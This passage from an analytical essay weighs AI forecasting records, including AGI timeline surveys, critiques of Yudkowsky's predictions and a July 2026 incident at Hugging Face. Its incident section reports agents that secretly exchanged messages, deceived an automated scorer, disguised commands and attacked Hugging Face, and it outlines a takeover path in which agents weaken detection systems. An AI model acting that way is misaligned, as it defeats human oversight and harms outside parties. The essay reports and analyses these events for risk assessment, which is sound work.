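These surveys defined human-level AI differently, so small differences between the rows mean little. The 2026 dates also look earlier than they are, because both groups gave AGI only an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Adjusting for that puts the experts' date for a 50% chance of AGI in the late 2050s. The clearest change is between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated almost all of the previous year's questions, and the median date moved 13 years earlier.

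Forecasts about particular abilities have been less favorable to the argument. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024. The median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

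Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel came closer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or help substantially, by 2040. But a quarter of the experts put the chance at 30%. Even Todd, one of the more bullish members of the panel, had given a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

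Even people who had just raised their forecasts still set them too low. In spring 2026, the panel predicted how long a software task the best AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best AI at the start of the survey could complete tasks of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a new model reached 3.1 hours.

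In Todd's comparison of forecasts for the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Those leaders are probably more strongly selected for enthusiasm about AI than anyone else, but correcting for that by moving their predicted dates decades later would have made some of the best available forecasts much less accurate.

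These results count heavily against the correction that AI Impacts proposed, but selection may still have affected the experts. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2035, randomly chosen people who had studied the subject would have said 2065, and selection led the experts to say 2045. The experts' date would be 10 years too late, and removing the effect of selection would make it 30 years too late. AI Impacts had set aside any biases it hadn't considered, and a larger one seems to have made almost everyone expect progress too late.

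The argument could also still prove right about human-level AI itself. The 2026 panel's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a highly skilled professional at nearly all the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If that takes until 2070, the AGI researchers who said 2033 will have been decades too early, even if many particular abilities arrived earlier than forecast.

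This case is a reason for caution about arguing that the AI safety community exaggerates the risk because it attracts people who are already alarmed. AI Impacts was probably right that enthusiasts choose to work on AI, but the people it compared them with were less accurate.

### Worried forecasters who erred both ways

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over most of the work of improving AI. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that real progress was running at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed. The group had also wrongly expected that China would have combined its AI projects by then, and that AI would matter more to the public than it did in a survey the group used.

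Three months later, the group had erred in the other direction. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up came from AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of this had been less than 4%. They now expect AI to be able to replace a leading company's human researchers at some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

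Ben Garfinkel examined a much longer record in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky had begun to write as though AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel thought many people, especially newcomers, were giving this opinion too much weight. Garfinkel listed several of Yudkowsky's forecasts and arguments that he considered dramatic and overconfident. The last row below describes a mistake that, as Garfinkel notes, Yudkowsky has discussed himself.

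| What Yudkowsky thought | When | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default | 1999 | Too soon and too dangerous |
| His own small team would build an AI beyond human level, probably by 2010 | 2001 | Too soon |
| A small team with a few insights and little computing power could suddenly create an AI that took over | 2008 | Probably too sudden |
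| The chance of doom was about 50%, on arguments that Garfinkel thought had large gaps | Early 2010s | Too high for the evidence, in Garfinkel's view |
| He could try to build advanced AI without solving how to make it safe | Before about 2003 | Not worried enough, by his own later standards |

Most of these errors made the world look more dangerous than it was, or made AI look closer. But Garfinkel had looked for examples of that kind, and he called them cherry-picked and said a fuller survey would give a better impression of Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the first forecast, although Garfinkel thought it too similar to his later views on AI to ignore. The 2008 forecast looks mixed now. AI companies have needed vast computing power, which Yudkowsky had thought unnecessary, but AI has begun to speed up its own development, as he expected.

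Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought people with cleaner records had mostly avoided large claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but after correcting for that he would still have given Yudkowsky's general outlook a lot of weight. He also thought it significant that effective altruists had shifted strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. That shift is weaker evidence than he suggests, since an influential writer can persuade readers whether or not he is right.

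Rohin Shah objected that precise probabilities matter for practical decisions. For example, preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one possible future in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, but in more than half if that risk is below 50%.

In comments under *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel accepted that he hadn't properly defended his view of how much weight Yudkowsky deserved, and said he might drop one of his examples. But he still thought that the first person to take an idea seriously could be a poor judge of how likely it is to be true. Overconfidence can lead someone to adopt an idea early, and pioneers may also become attached to their theories.

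Overconfidence can make an estimate of risk too low as well as too high. One simple correction is to halve the estimate's log-odds, which lowers 99% to 91% and raises 1% to 9%. If Yudkowsky's record is a reason to lower his estimate, then the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the olympiad is also a reason to raise their very low estimates of the risk.

### Why fast progress may not mean great danger

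People who underestimated the speed of AI progress may still have judged its danger correctly, because how likely AI is to transform the world is a separate question from how likely it is to cause a catastrophe if it does. The resolved forecasts are almost entirely about how capable AI will become. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically valuable thinking by 2100, yet put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12%. If they became certain that such AI was coming and changed nothing else, their estimate would rise only to about 0.13%.

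Speed matters more to people who think fast progress is dangerous in itself, because it leaves less time to make AI safe. The median member of the 2026 expert panel put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. An expert who considered only these two possibilities, and who raised the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, should raise their risk estimate from 3.6% to 6.8%. Even certainty about rapid progress would raise it only to 10%.

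The panel's newest results show that people can come to expect more from AI without becoming pessimistic about it. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, as it had nine months earlier. Experts' average rating rose by 0.20 levels and superforecasters' by 0.39. Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly sooner than experts do.

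Yet 70% of the superforecasters and 58% of the experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. These answers suggest that superforecasters have changed their minds about speed without adopting the AI safety community's view of the danger. They don't show that the panel thinks AI is safe, because someone can expect a good outcome and still see a 5% chance of a terrible one.

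Specialists can also agree on what AI can do but disagree about what will follow. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), researchers described hypothetical test results to eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, and asked what each result would mean for AI progress and society. They asked because people already disagreed about how to interpret such tests. Some thought AI that could automate AI research would transform the economy, while others doubted it.

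Still, people who were badly surprised by AI's progress have learned that they understand the technology less well than they thought. They should probably be less certain about its danger too. For someone whose estimate is close to zero, that usually means raising it somewhat, because the estimate can rise much further than it can fall.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI systems' behaviour is more direct evidence about danger than their test scores. The most serious case so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found when they investigated.

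About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. Within four hours, they had a method for getting the answer to any task in the test. But they believed the automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mostly to find out more about the scorer.

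Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected something much milder. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she says she had wrongly thought that only a few agents were involved, that they had left each other occasional notes, and that they wanted to steal the answers. She was also surprised that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others. In about 7% of the records she and her colleagues examined, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another.

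So a researcher who was already worried about AI had underestimated how badly these agents behaved. Cotra now thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In her scenario, agents would first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them. She thinks agents will probably be capable of setting up such an operation within six months. She also fears that later groups of agents will conceal their activity better, so there may be no further warning as clear as this one.

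Some readers of her essay were calmer. One suggested that the agents were simply trying hard to complete their task, and that sending messages and hiding information had helped them do it. Another blamed OpenAI's precautions and asked why it hadn't run the test on machines with no internet connection. A third listed ways AI might take over and thought most of them wouldn't be available within six months.

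The cheating alone does little to decide between these readings. Developers train agents to get high scores, so even someone who thought AI fairly safe could have predicted that capable agents would look for shortcuts. The sacrifices and disguised commands are harder to explain this way, and defenders of the community can reasonably give them more weight. But the agents used their tricks to fool an automated scorer, and Cotra says they weren't trying very hard to keep humans from noticing.

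Better security might have prevented this break-in, but the investigators doubt that it would be enough in future. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to Cotra, the agents kept working together even after they had found the answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. This makes it hard to dismiss the July incident as one company's accident, although we can't tell how often agents misbehave without also knowing how many were running.

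METR wants companies to investigate what motivated their agents and how training produced those motives. Such work could help settle the dispute. The calmer reading would look more plausible if agents stopped deceiving people once their developers fixed badly designed tests, while Cotra's would look more plausible if agents kept deceiving people in unrelated work.

The incident may justify a higher estimate of risk now, but an estimate from 2022 must be judged by the evidence available then. To count the incident against such an estimate, defenders would have to show that the earlier evidence had already made this behaviour likely.

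### The absence of a catastrophe

Critics can point out that AI has become far more capable since 2022 without causing a catastrophe. When more than a thousand agents escaped their restrictions in July, people found out, investigated and published the results. On this reading, companies can notice and correct problems while they are still small.

Defenders reply that the danger they fear begins when AI can overpower or outmanoeuvre the people in charge of it. If no system has yet been able to do that, humanity's survival so far shows very little about what will happen when one can.

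Even without that objection, survival would barely favour a low estimate over a moderate one, as the example of Anna and Ben showed. It would count much more against a confident prediction of early disaster. If one person had put the chance of extinction by 2010 at 90% and another at 1%, survival would favour the second by about 10 to 1. That is why Yudkowsky's forecast about nanotechnology now looks so bad. Estimates of the risk by 2100 are much harder to test this way, because most of the danger they describe lies in the future.

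### Questions due in 2030

The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought it unlikely that he would.

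Other questions concern American spending on computer research, the share of people in developed countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. The last two should help show whether AI is changing society as much as some forecasters expect. There are also questions about deaths in public health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons, which test how well people judge dangers other than AI.

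The institute will then check again whether the more accurate forecasters give higher or lower estimates of existential risk. It will have five to eight years of forecasts and more questions on which something important could have happened. If the best forecasters are clearly more worried or clearly less worried than the rest, that will be better evidence about the direction of the community's error than any forecasting record provides today.
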